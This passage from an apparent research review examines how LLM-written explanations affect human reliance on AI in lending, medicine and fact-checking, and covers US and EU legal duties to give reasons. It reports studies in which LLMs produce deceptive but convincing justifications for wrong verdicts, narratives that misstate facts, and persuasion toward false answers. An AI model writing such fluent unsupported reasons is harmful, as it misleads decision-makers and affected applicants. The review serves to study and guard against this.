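| Outcome | Type of analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Confirmatory | No significant difference between the four conditions |
| Reliance | Confirmatory | Significantly higher with neutral text than with the prediction alone; no further rise with extreme persuasion |
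| Link between confidence and accuracy | Confirmatory | No evidence that text changed it |
| Reliance on wrong predictions | Exploratory | Rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more |
| Time per decision | Exploratory | Much longer with extremely persuasive text |
| Share of people who beat the AI | Exploratory | 30% with the prediction alone, 31% with neutral text, 23% and 24% with persuasive text; not a significant difference |

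Neutral text was enough to increase reliance on the AI, which contradicts the idea that persuasive wording is what makes people follow it. The increase was not statistically significant with mildly persuasive text, and it seemed to taper off with extremely persuasive text. Marusich and colleagues suggest that participants may not have found the extreme text convincing, which is plausible because it contained exaggerated and manipulative language. A lender that tells its LLM to write in a sober tone therefore shouldn't assume that its loan officers will judge the model's output as they would without the text.

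The lack of a detected effect on accuracy is harder to interpret. It doesn't support the researchers' expectation that text makes decisions worse on average, or the hope that it makes them better. But the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people accept both its right and wrong answers 5 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by only 2 points. With 80 people in each condition and 20 answers from each person, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two conditions' average accuracy by about 1.6 points.

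The signs that readers were worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones are the most worrying part of the study and also the least certain. The researchers analyzed right and wrong predictions separately only after seeing that reliance rose without a gain in accuracy, and they report no statistical test of the difference. The pattern fits the X-ray experiment, in which medical readers accepted more wrong suggestions with text-only explanations than with the other kinds.

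By contrast, in the exam study by Palod and colleagues described earlier, arguments for the answer raised discernment from about 6 points to 16. If that rise isn't chance, it may be because most people can't judge a bare answer to a hard physics problem, while an argument at least shows them some working. People who already have an X-ray or a table of facts can form their own view, and a text may pull them away from it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but a loan officer with a full file seems closer to the people with the X-ray or table.

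Participants also found out immediately whether each answer was right, which few professionals do. A loan officer learns about a default months or years later, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. With less feedback, officers may find it harder to notice that fluent explanations often accompany wrong scores.

### Why popular narratives may not improve decisions

Generated narratives look much more successful when researchers ask people for their opinion of them. Martens and colleagues surveyed 36 data scientists in addition to the lay readers mentioned earlier. The data scientists found the narratives convincing in 78% of cases. Of the 66 lay readers, 92% said the narratives were easy to interpret, and 92% also considered them a valuable addition to AI models.

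The same researchers also tested comprehension by asking 68 lay people to imagine working at a bank and answer questions about a credit model's assessments. Each person answered every type of question twice, for different applicants, once with a narrative and once with a SHAP plot, a chart of the attributions.

| Question | With narrative | With SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% correct | 33.8% correct |
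| How would changes in two inputs affect the decision? | 64.7% correct | 48.5% correct |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% correct | 61.7% correct |
| Would you grant the credit? | 44.1% agreed with the model | 44.1% agreed with the model |

The first two differences are statistically significant, and the first is very large. Narratives clearly helped these readers understand what the model had done, which is useful for anyone who can't read the chart they would otherwise be given. Readers took about 10% longer to answer with narratives, but the extra time seems to have helped, since people who took longer over a narrative tended to answer more accurately.

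But understanding a model's decision is different from knowing whether to accept it. Only the last question in the test concerned a decision, and on that question the narratives didn't change how often people agreed with the model. The researchers didn't report agreement separately for right and wrong assessments, so the test can't show whether narratives affect over-reliance or discernment. The test also compared narratives with SHAP plots, while Marusich and colleagues compared them with a prediction alone, so both results can be true. A narrative can be far easier to understand than a chart without making readers' decisions more accurate than the prediction alone would.

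One of the narratives that Martens and colleagues print shows why a high rating for convincingness doesn't guarantee accuracy. It explains why the model refused a loan to a young unemployed man, and it states that he lives in his own house, although the data table above it lists him as renting. It also describes his savings of less than 100 Deutschmarks as a "significant savings amount". A reader who sees only the narrative can't spot the housing error, which reads as naturally as the rest. Five of the data scientists complained that the narratives relied on assumptions that weren't necessarily correct, and one objection quoted from the survey was that a narrative was "postulating beyond the facts".

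Ratings of usefulness can also mislead. Kayser and colleagues asked participants after each X-ray how useful the explanation had been for deciding whether the AI was right. Participants gave higher ratings when they agreed with the AI. They also did so when their own answer was right, so the ratings had some value. But an explanation that persuades people to agree with a wrong output may get a good rating partly because it persuaded them. A vendor's customer survey can't distinguish explanations that persuade from those that improve decisions, so a bank that wants to know whether generated memos improve its lending has to compare decisions made with and without them.

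### What 27 articles show about explanations in general

Individual experiments with a few hundred people give noisy answers, and a meta-analysis can pool them. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. All of them asked people to choose between options and measured how often they chose correctly. Haag expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference:

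effect = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation of accuracy

People who received AI predictions with explanations did much better than people who had no help, with an effect of 0.52. Most of that benefit appears to come from the predictions. Explained predictions had an effect of only 0.09 compared with predictions alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16, across 7,706 participants. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 0.09 is a gain of about one point.

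Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag graded each study for risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment and the exclusion of participants after the experiment had started. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies, the last of which is not significantly different from zero. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and narrowly lost statistical significance.

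The effect did not differ significantly between types of explanation. It was 0.11 for attributions (such as those from SHAP), 0.07 for explanations that showed similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag reasonably argues that what matters is how well an explanation fits the task, but the meta-analysis doesn't test this because few of the studies measured fit.

Haag's meta-analysis had no separate category for narratives written by LLMs, so its result can't be applied to them directly. It also excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, such as the X-ray study. Still, Marusich and colleagues found no difference in accuracy, which is what one would expect if narratives have the same effect as earlier kinds of explanations.

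The average of 0.09 also doesn't show whether readers became more discerning, because Haag's measure counts only correct decisions. Readers could produce a small positive effect by getting slightly better at spotting errors, or just by accepting more of the AI's outputs if the AI in most of these experiments was right more often than wrong. To distinguish the two, a meta-analysis would need each study to report how often people accepted right outputs and how often they accepted wrong ones.

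### Doctors, explanations and citations

Explanations don't always help experts. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed data from expert dermatologists and found that adding explanations to AI advice did not make them more accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

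An LLM can also cite sources for its answer, which in principle lets a doctor check it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They used CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then has an LLM (Llama-4 Scout in this study) answer a question with linked citations. The 46 participants were dermatology specialists and trainees from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

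The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Chanda and colleagues then looked at the cases in which only the physician or only CORA had been right.

| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to the right answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
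| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician gave up the right answer | 65% (15 of 23) | 8% (2 of 25) |
| Difference | 12 points | 26 points |

Physicians changed their minds far more often when the sources seemed to support CORA, and they did so almost as readily when CORA was wrong as when it was right. The bottom row shows a form of discernment that covers only cases where the physician and CORA disagreed. It was lower when the sources seemed supportive (12 points versus 26), but the difference could be chance because there were only 48 cases in which CORA was wrong and the physician was right.

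The physicians had some reason to trust answers that seemed well sourced. Three physicians had rated the sources for 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the three thought the sources supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. This implies that 85% of its right answers and 46% of its wrong ones (11 of 24) had apparent support. The likelihood ratio is about 1.9, so apparent support is a useful but modest clue. The physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 such cases, so they seem to have treated apparent support as a much stronger clue than it is.

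CORA answered 87.5% of those 192 questions correctly, a higher share than the physicians got right with its help across the whole study. The sets of questions differ slightly, but the result is consistent with other trials. As *AI Consilium* reports, Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did well. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors working with AI did better than those using conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. These trials compared having an AI with not having one, so they can't show how much the AI's reasons contributed.

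Chanda and colleagues' study can't isolate the effect of citations. Every physician saw them, so no group received CORA's answer alone, and part of the improvement may come from taking a second look at the question. The physicians also judged which sources were supportive. They were told to do this separately from whether they believed the answer, but someone who already finds an answer persuasive may read its sources generously. In that case, the belief would have produced the rating. A randomised trial could settle this by showing the same right and wrong answers to different physicians, some with sources that support the answer, some with sources that only seem to, and some with none.

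## What makes reasons convincing and what helps readers find errors

To learn which feature of an explanation changes readers' minds, researchers vary one feature, such as length or expressed confidence, independently of whether the output is right. If readers trust the longer text more, the writing must be the reason, because the outputs are equally accurate. An experiment that only compares an explanation with no explanation can't show which feature mattered.

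### Length and expressed confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 301 people LLM answers to exam or trivia questions. Each person read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each was right. The exam questions were too hard for most participants, and the researchers asked people given trivia questions not to look anything up, so participants mostly had to judge from the text.

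In the first experiment, participants read ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. Given one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one as more probable about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The LLMs' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that readers didn't get from the explanations.

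In the second experiment, the LLMs had to say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer, and give a long explanation, a short one or none beyond that phrase. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words and its short ones 34. Each question appeared about equally often in all nine combinations, so neither the length nor the stated confidence indicated whether the answer was right.

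Readers were more confident in an answer when the LLM worded it more confidently and when the explanation was longer. The extra length didn't help them find errors. They ranked right answers above wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with only a phrase stating the LLM's confidence, and the data favour no real difference between the two. Similarly, a longer credit memo may raise a loan officer's trust in a score without giving the officer better grounds for that trust.

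The experiment doesn't completely separate style from content. A longer explanation contains more reasons as well as more words, and an LLM made to sound unsure may invent doubts. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and the right answer is that they then have the same velocity. The "not sure" version included the doubt that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Length can't fully explain the increased trust either, since neutral text raised reliance in the persuasion experiment by Marusich and colleagues, where the explanations had similar lengths.

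### One-sided arguments

LLM-written arguments can change people's minds even about everyday matters. *Arguments that Alter Minds* used 100 common-sense questions, each with its accepted answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. People saw each answer with the argument for it, the argument against it or both, and rated its plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each version. The baseline ratings, made without arguments, came from an earlier study.

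One question is where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the accepted answer is the bedroom. GPT-4o argued against this by pointing out that many people share a bedroom. That would matter if the person in the question shared one, but the argument contains no evidence that they do. "Mounting card debt" in the loan sentence would also matter if it were true, but it too is given without evidence.

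The table gives the average ratings. The first row is calculated from the changes that the paper reports.

| Arguments shown | Social questions: right answer | Wrong answer | Gap | General questions: right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
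| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Arguments for a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point, and arguments against a right answer lowered its rating by more than a point. Every type of argument, including the balanced pair, reduced the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers.

Arguments for a right answer also lowered its rating. The paper suggests that readers become doubtful when someone argues for the obvious. The rating scale may have contributed, since its midpoint was labelled "plausible" and the arguments were meant to show that an answer was plausible. The earlier raters may also simply have been more generous. Comparing the new groups with each other avoids that last problem. The same wrong answers averaged 2.81 and 2.86 after an argument for them, but 1.85 and 1.96 after an argument against them.

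These readers could have relied on their own experience, so being able to judge a question doesn't fully protect people from a one-sided argument. Arguments for wrong answers swayed LLM judges more easily, raising the ratings from OpenAI's models by 0.88 and 1.03 points, about twice as much as they raised human ratings.

### Reasons for wrong verdicts

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of a wrong verdict from the effect of the reasons given for it. They asked 1,192 people in the United States to rate the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 to 5. An AI then called each statement true or false, and was wrong about half the time. About half of the participants also saw a reason for the verdict. Participants could then revise their rating.

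The researchers produced "deceptive" reasons by having GPT-3 complete a sentence such as "This is TRUE because" for a false headline. A lender does much the same when it asks an LLM to explain a score that happens to be wrong. But the researchers kept only the better explanations, so a typical one might have less effect. The honest and deceptive texts didn't differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so those features probably didn't cause the results.

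For news headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by an estimated 1.72. Adding a reason increased these effects by an estimated 0.32 and 0.72 points. The participants had no sources to consult, so they could check the reasons only against what they already knew.

The paper's title refers to a different, weaker result. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers hadn't registered this comparison in advance, and the difference may partly reflect the rating scale. A person who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by one point but down by three, so an honest explanation has less room to change the rating.

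Some readers noticed bad logic. When a deceptive explanation didn't logically support the verdict, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower, but belief in true headlines wasn't significantly different. People who scored well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers weren't significantly better protected. Those who said they knew the topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.

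The trivia results are harder to trust because the paper mislabels one of its examples. It treats the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

*When AI Persuades* (2026) treats misleading explanations as a security problem because an attacker could change how much people trust a prediction by changing how the explanation frames it, without changing the prediction itself.

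### Telling readers when the model is unsure

Since readers respond to expressed confidence, one remedy is to make the wording match the model's reliability. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings in their existing data where the LLM's wording happened to match its internal probability, for example where it said "not sure" and the probability was low. In this subset, readers estimated the LLM's accuracy more closely and were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

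The researchers didn't show matched explanations to new readers. The matching also didn't make people's own answers to the exam questions more accurate, because people could tell when to doubt the LLM but didn't know what to answer instead. Across the exam experiments, people who overrode the LLM were right 33% of the time, but would have been right 39% of the time if they had kept its answers. A warning of uncertainty is more useful to a loan officer who can ask for another bank statement than to one who can only approve or refuse.

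The warning also has to vary with the model's reliability. If an LLM hedges every sentence, as it might under a strict version of the evidence-bounded prompts described earlier, readers cannot tell from the hedging which outputs are unreliable.

*Show me the evidence* tested explanations of why a model was unsure. A 14-billion-parameter LLM judged eight factual claims as true or false and gave a certainty percentage for each. It judged half of them correctly. The 208 participants could open two evidence documents for each claim, and had up to five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. One group read reasons for the verdict. Another group read about passages that agreed or conflicted, and how these affected the AI's certainty. A third group saw only the verdict and the percentage.

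| What the text explained | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| The verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| The uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. Readers of uncertainty explanations used the fewest wrong verdicts, but they also declined to use 28.6% of the right ones, compared with 23.9% for readers of verdict explanations. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, because all the decisions about wrong verdicts concerned the same four claims. Declining a right verdict did less harm than in most experiments, because it meant doing more research rather than giving a wrong answer. The paper doesn't report how long each group took.

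Some participants found the uncertainty explanations confusing. The AI judged a claim about windmills "false" with 31% certainty, which is hard to interpret when the only alternative is "true". One reason given for the uncertainty was that the evidence contained "expended to" where the claim had "invested in building". A reader would have to work out why such similar wording should make the verdict less certain.

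The percentage did affect people, who used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. But the researchers had chosen the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were right no more often than the others. Following the percentage therefore couldn't improve anyone's decisions, though following a well-calibrated one could have.

### Showing the evidence

The fact-checking experiment shows that people will read evidence if it is easy to reach. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Every group could open the evidence, so the results don't show how many errors it prevented.

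Explanations partly replaced this reading. In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Relying on an explanation saves effort if it represents the documents accurately. The explanations in this study quoted the evidence, and the researchers had edited some of them, so an unchecked memo might be a less safe substitute for the documents.

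The researchers had first given participants unlimited time to decide whether a claim was true, but participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then added the time limit and changed the question so that participants would pay attention to the AI. Some readers may not need an AI's verdict when a file contains only two documents, but reading all of a long medical or criminal file may take hours.

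How readers get access to the evidence also matters. *Show me the evidence* describes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which linking to sources in LLM answers reduced over-reliance, although people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had checked that the linked pages were correct. People who didn't open them may have been responding to how the sources looked, which can also mislead. In the dermatology trial by Chanda and colleagues, physicians often gave up right answers when the sources seemed to support a wrong one.

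Putting the relevant passage next to the claim removes the need to click. For the loan applicant, a memo could print the card balance from the statement beside the phrase "mounting card debt", and the officer would see only one figure. In the X-ray experiment, combining text with saliency maps also helped in some cases but not all.

Even so, readers can misjudge the evidence. The fact-checking interface hid source names, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

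*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) is a doctoral thesis that reprints this experiment as a chapter, so it is not a second test of the idea.

### Giving reasons for and against

An explanation can also include the case against the model's output. Si and colleagues tested this for fact-checking in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024). Giving people reasons on both sides reduced over-reliance compared with a single explanation, but was not clearly better than giving them search results.

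The exam study by Palod and colleagues is a more recent test. Besides the groups described earlier, it had one group that read DeepSeek R1's full reasoning and another that read a summary of it. The researchers also calculated "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discernment | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
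| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

These figures don't support two of Palod and colleagues' conclusions. People who saw only the answer had the highest rate of false trust, although the paper describes one-sided explanations as increasing it. People who saw the full reasoning distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as those who saw arguments for and against, which the paper calls the only format that truly helped. Readers of the full reasoning did accept more answers of both kinds, so which of these two formats is better depends on whether it is worse to accept a wrong answer or to reject a right one.

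Compared with arguments for the answer alone, adding arguments against it lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 points and acceptance of right ones by 6.3. This improved overall accuracy because the researchers had arranged for half the answers to be wrong. If the same shifts occurred with an AI that was right 80% of the time,

change in accuracy = 0.8 × (−6.3) + 0.2 × 11.1 = −2.8 points

The two effects cancel out when the AI is right about 64% of the time. With a more accurate AI, counterarguments are worth including only if accepting an error does more harm than rejecting a correct output, as it may in a criminal case.

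The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so a difference of 11 points would arise by chance roughly one time in nine. The text with both sides could be up to 500 words, twice the limit for the one-sided version, and the researchers don't report how much longer people took to read it.

Counterarguments seemed to help people who said they couldn't solve a problem. When shown arguments on both sides, they judged 56.7% of cases correctly, 10 percentage points more than when shown only the answer. But people who said they knew the solution judged 61.5% correctly with arguments on both sides, 18.5 points less than with the answer alone. This drop probably rests on few judgments, but it fits the common-sense experiment, where people could already tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well and arguments on both sides made the two seem more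 alike.

The arguments themselves suggest a reason. When the LLM argued against a correct solution to an integral, it listed mistakes that somebody might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without finding any in the solution. Readers who can follow the mathematics may see that this is no objection. Others may take it for one, and even a knowledgeable reader may start to doubt their own correct answer.

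### Asking for the reader's judgment first

Another option is to have people decide before they see the model's output, so that they look at the case with an open mind. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with just showing an explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

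People who decide first can still be misled by a bad explanation. In the study by Danry and colleagues, participants rated each headline before seeing the AI's reasons, and wrong reasons still changed their ratings. The physicians in the dermatology trial also answered first. Some then gave up right answers, and in 61 of the 171 cases where only the AI was right, they kept their own wrong answer. Neither study had a group that saw the AI's output from the start, so they can't show whether deciding first made people less likely to give up right answers or more likely to keep wrong ones.

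Requiring officers to judge each case before they read the memo is likely to take a lot of time, because they have to work through every case, including the many in which the model is right. A lender could reduce the work by requiring a first judgment in only a random sample of cases. It would also have a record of how often officers changed their minds after reading a memo, which it can't get if they see the memo from the beginning.

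### Forecasts that nobody can check in time

The experiments on these remedies used exam problems, headlines and factual claims that could already be marked right or wrong when people made their decisions. A loan officer can check how long an applicant has been in a job but not whether the applicant will default, and even the eventual outcome won't show whether 18% was the right estimate.

Showing the evidence can still expose unsupported wording in such a case. The officer could see that nothing in the file justifies "financial distress", but couldn't tell from it whether the risk is 18% or 12%. Asking officers to judge first would give the lender a second forecast, but their forecast may be less accurate than the model's.

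Forecasts usually have real reasons on both sides, so arguments for and against suit them in that respect. But two arguments of equal length may make the outcome seem like a toss-up. In the common-sense experiment, balanced arguments moved right answers towards the middle of the scale. A memo with both sides should therefore also give the 18% and show that, in the model's calculation, the reasons for a higher risk outweighed the savings.

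Readers can also learn from feedback how far to trust a model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), LLMs persuaded people to accept false answers to science questions. When participants could find out the truth, they adjusted their trust to the LLM's record, though far from perfectly. Even people who realised that an LLM was unreliable couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

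Loan officers get much less useful feedback. Suppose an officer approves 50 applicants whose risk of default is 10% according to a model. On average, five would default, but three or seven would not be unusual. If the real risk were 15%, the average would be 7.5, so the officer could easily miss that the model was understating the risk by a third.

The lender has enough cases to see such a difference, and it could print the model's record beside the score, for example "of 1,000 past applicants with similar scores, 100 defaulted". It can do this only for scores at which it has made loans. If it has always refused applicants above 15%, it has no data of its own on how many people with a score of 18% would have repaid.

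## Legal duties to give reasons

If the lender in the invented case refuses the applicant, the law in many countries requires it to give reasons. The lender may have an LLM write them, but it remains responsible for their content. US credit law mainly requires an accurate list of factors, while EU law also requires an explanation that a layperson can understand.

### Refusal notices in the United States

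The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to a statement of reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

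Suppose the lender refused the applicant because of the 18% score alone.

| Possible reason | Allowed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | Yes | The model scored it (+0.40) |
| High use of card limits | Yes | The model scored it (+0.35) |
| Recent change of address | Yes | The model scored it (+0.20) |
| Unstable employment | No | The model scored the length of one job, not stability |
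| Mounting card debt | No | The model scored a single reading |
| Financial distress | No | It was not an input |
| Score outside the lender's limit | No | Regulation B treats this as insufficient |

The notice has to report what the lender used, so "financial distress" would be the wrong reason even if the applicant were in distress. The legal test is therefore close to faithfulness. Regulation B's sample form has separate boxes for "length of employment" and "temporary or irregular employment". An LLM that turns eight months in a job into "unstable employment" has in effect given the second reason when the lender used the first.

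The law also requires less than an LLM tends to write. Under the commentary, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The lender therefore didn't need to include the invented story about distress. But the lender doesn't have to mention factors in the applicant's favour either, so a letter that leaves out the applicant's savings can be lawful even though it is one-sided.

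If, however, a loan officer refuses a loan because a generated memo mentions financial distress, then distress is a factor the lender actually considered, and a notice that lists only the applicant's job and card use is inaccurate. An accurate notice would reveal that the lender had acted on a claim with no support in the file.

To find the principal reasons, a lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Under the commentary, a lender can also use other methods if they produce substantially similar results. These comparisons suit scorecards that award separate points for each factor. SHAP with all applicants as the reference resembles the comparison with the average for all applicants, but a lender whose model has strong interactions between factors would still need to check that the results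 are similar.

The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give applicants specific reasons even when they use complex, opaque algorithms. Circular 2023-03 added that ticking the nearest box on the sample form isn't enough if the box doesn't describe the real reason. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

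The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, and neither contains an exception for models that are hard to explain. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025) notes that the CFPB regards such guidance as generally non-binding. It also reports that the agency is cutting back enforcement, which may matter more to lenders in practice. Applicants can still sue under the Act, though someone who receives a fluent but false reason may never suspect they have grounds to sue.

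### Explanation rights in the European Union

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person to meaningful information about the logic involved when an organisation makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means.

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found CK's creditworthiness too low. The Court held that CK could ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to CK's personal data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

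The judgment requires an explanation to be intelligible and to describe what the system actually did. An LLM makes it easy to write intelligible text, but it doesn't help establish that the text matches what the system did. A fluent explanation that misdescribes this would fail the second requirement.

The Court suggested that a company could tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This differs from a US list of factors. In the invented case, the recent move added 0.20 to the log-odds. If a settled address would only have removed that 0.20, the risk would have been 15.2%, still just above the lender's 15% limit. A US notice could therefore list the move, but it would be false to tell the applicant "you would have got the loan if you had not moved".

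If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can then compare the explanation with the system.

The GDPR right can apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Evidence of how much officers rely on the score could therefore matter legally. If generated memos make officers follow the score more often, as neutral text did in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the lender will find it harder to claim that a person really decided.

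Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further because it also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. "The model estimated an 18% risk, above our limit of 15%, and the officer followed it" would explain the system's role, but explaining the main elements of the decision would presumably require the reasons as well.

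It is not entirely clear when people can start using Article 86. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so a lawyer could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, which the postponed chapter defines, so applicants probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

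Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the right. For consumer loans, a 2023 directive lets people ask for human intervention and a comprehensible explanation of an automated credit assessment. Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026.

### Expert evidence and proposed Rule 707

Courts test reasons by questioning the person who gives them. In US federal courts, a judge first decides under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence whether an expert may testify. The side calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. The other side can then cross-examine the expert. If an expert relies on software such as STRmix, the judge examines the software too.

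Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a face-recognition result presented by a witness who "pressed the button" but doesn't know how the system works. Judge Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the evidence rules. Its proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability standards to such output whenever those standards would apply to the same opinion from a human witness.

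The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes the main objections. The American Association for Justice feared that courts would apply the rule to ordinary evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others expected the cost of technical experts to favour rich litigants. Some critics thought the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without a human expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this".

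In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but did not recommend adopting it.

| | Version published in 2025 | Revised draft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | "Machine-generated evidence" | Products of "artificial intelligence" |
| Expert needed to show reliability | No explicit requirement | Ordinarily yes; other proof in exceptional circumstances |
| Advance notice to the other side | Not in the rule | Required |
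| Exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a court can accept without proof |

Courts do not have to apply proposed Rule 707 and may never have to. The revised draft would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version of the rule more than three years away at the earliest. Outside experts who spoke to the committee in October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project.

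The draft is still useful for thinking about generated explanations because it allows a track record to replace an explanation. Its explanatory note advises courts to exclude most output from a process that nobody can explain, but lets a party overcome this with validation studies that show a low error rate. Huang and Grote similarly argue that a track record can justify belief in a model's score without an explanation.

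An LLM's explanation of its own answer should not replace validation, because it does not prove that the system is reliable. Validation also has to cover the step in question. For example, studies showing that a DNA program calculates accurate likelihood ratios don't measure how often an LLM misstates those ratios in a report.

### Cross-examining reasons that no person formed

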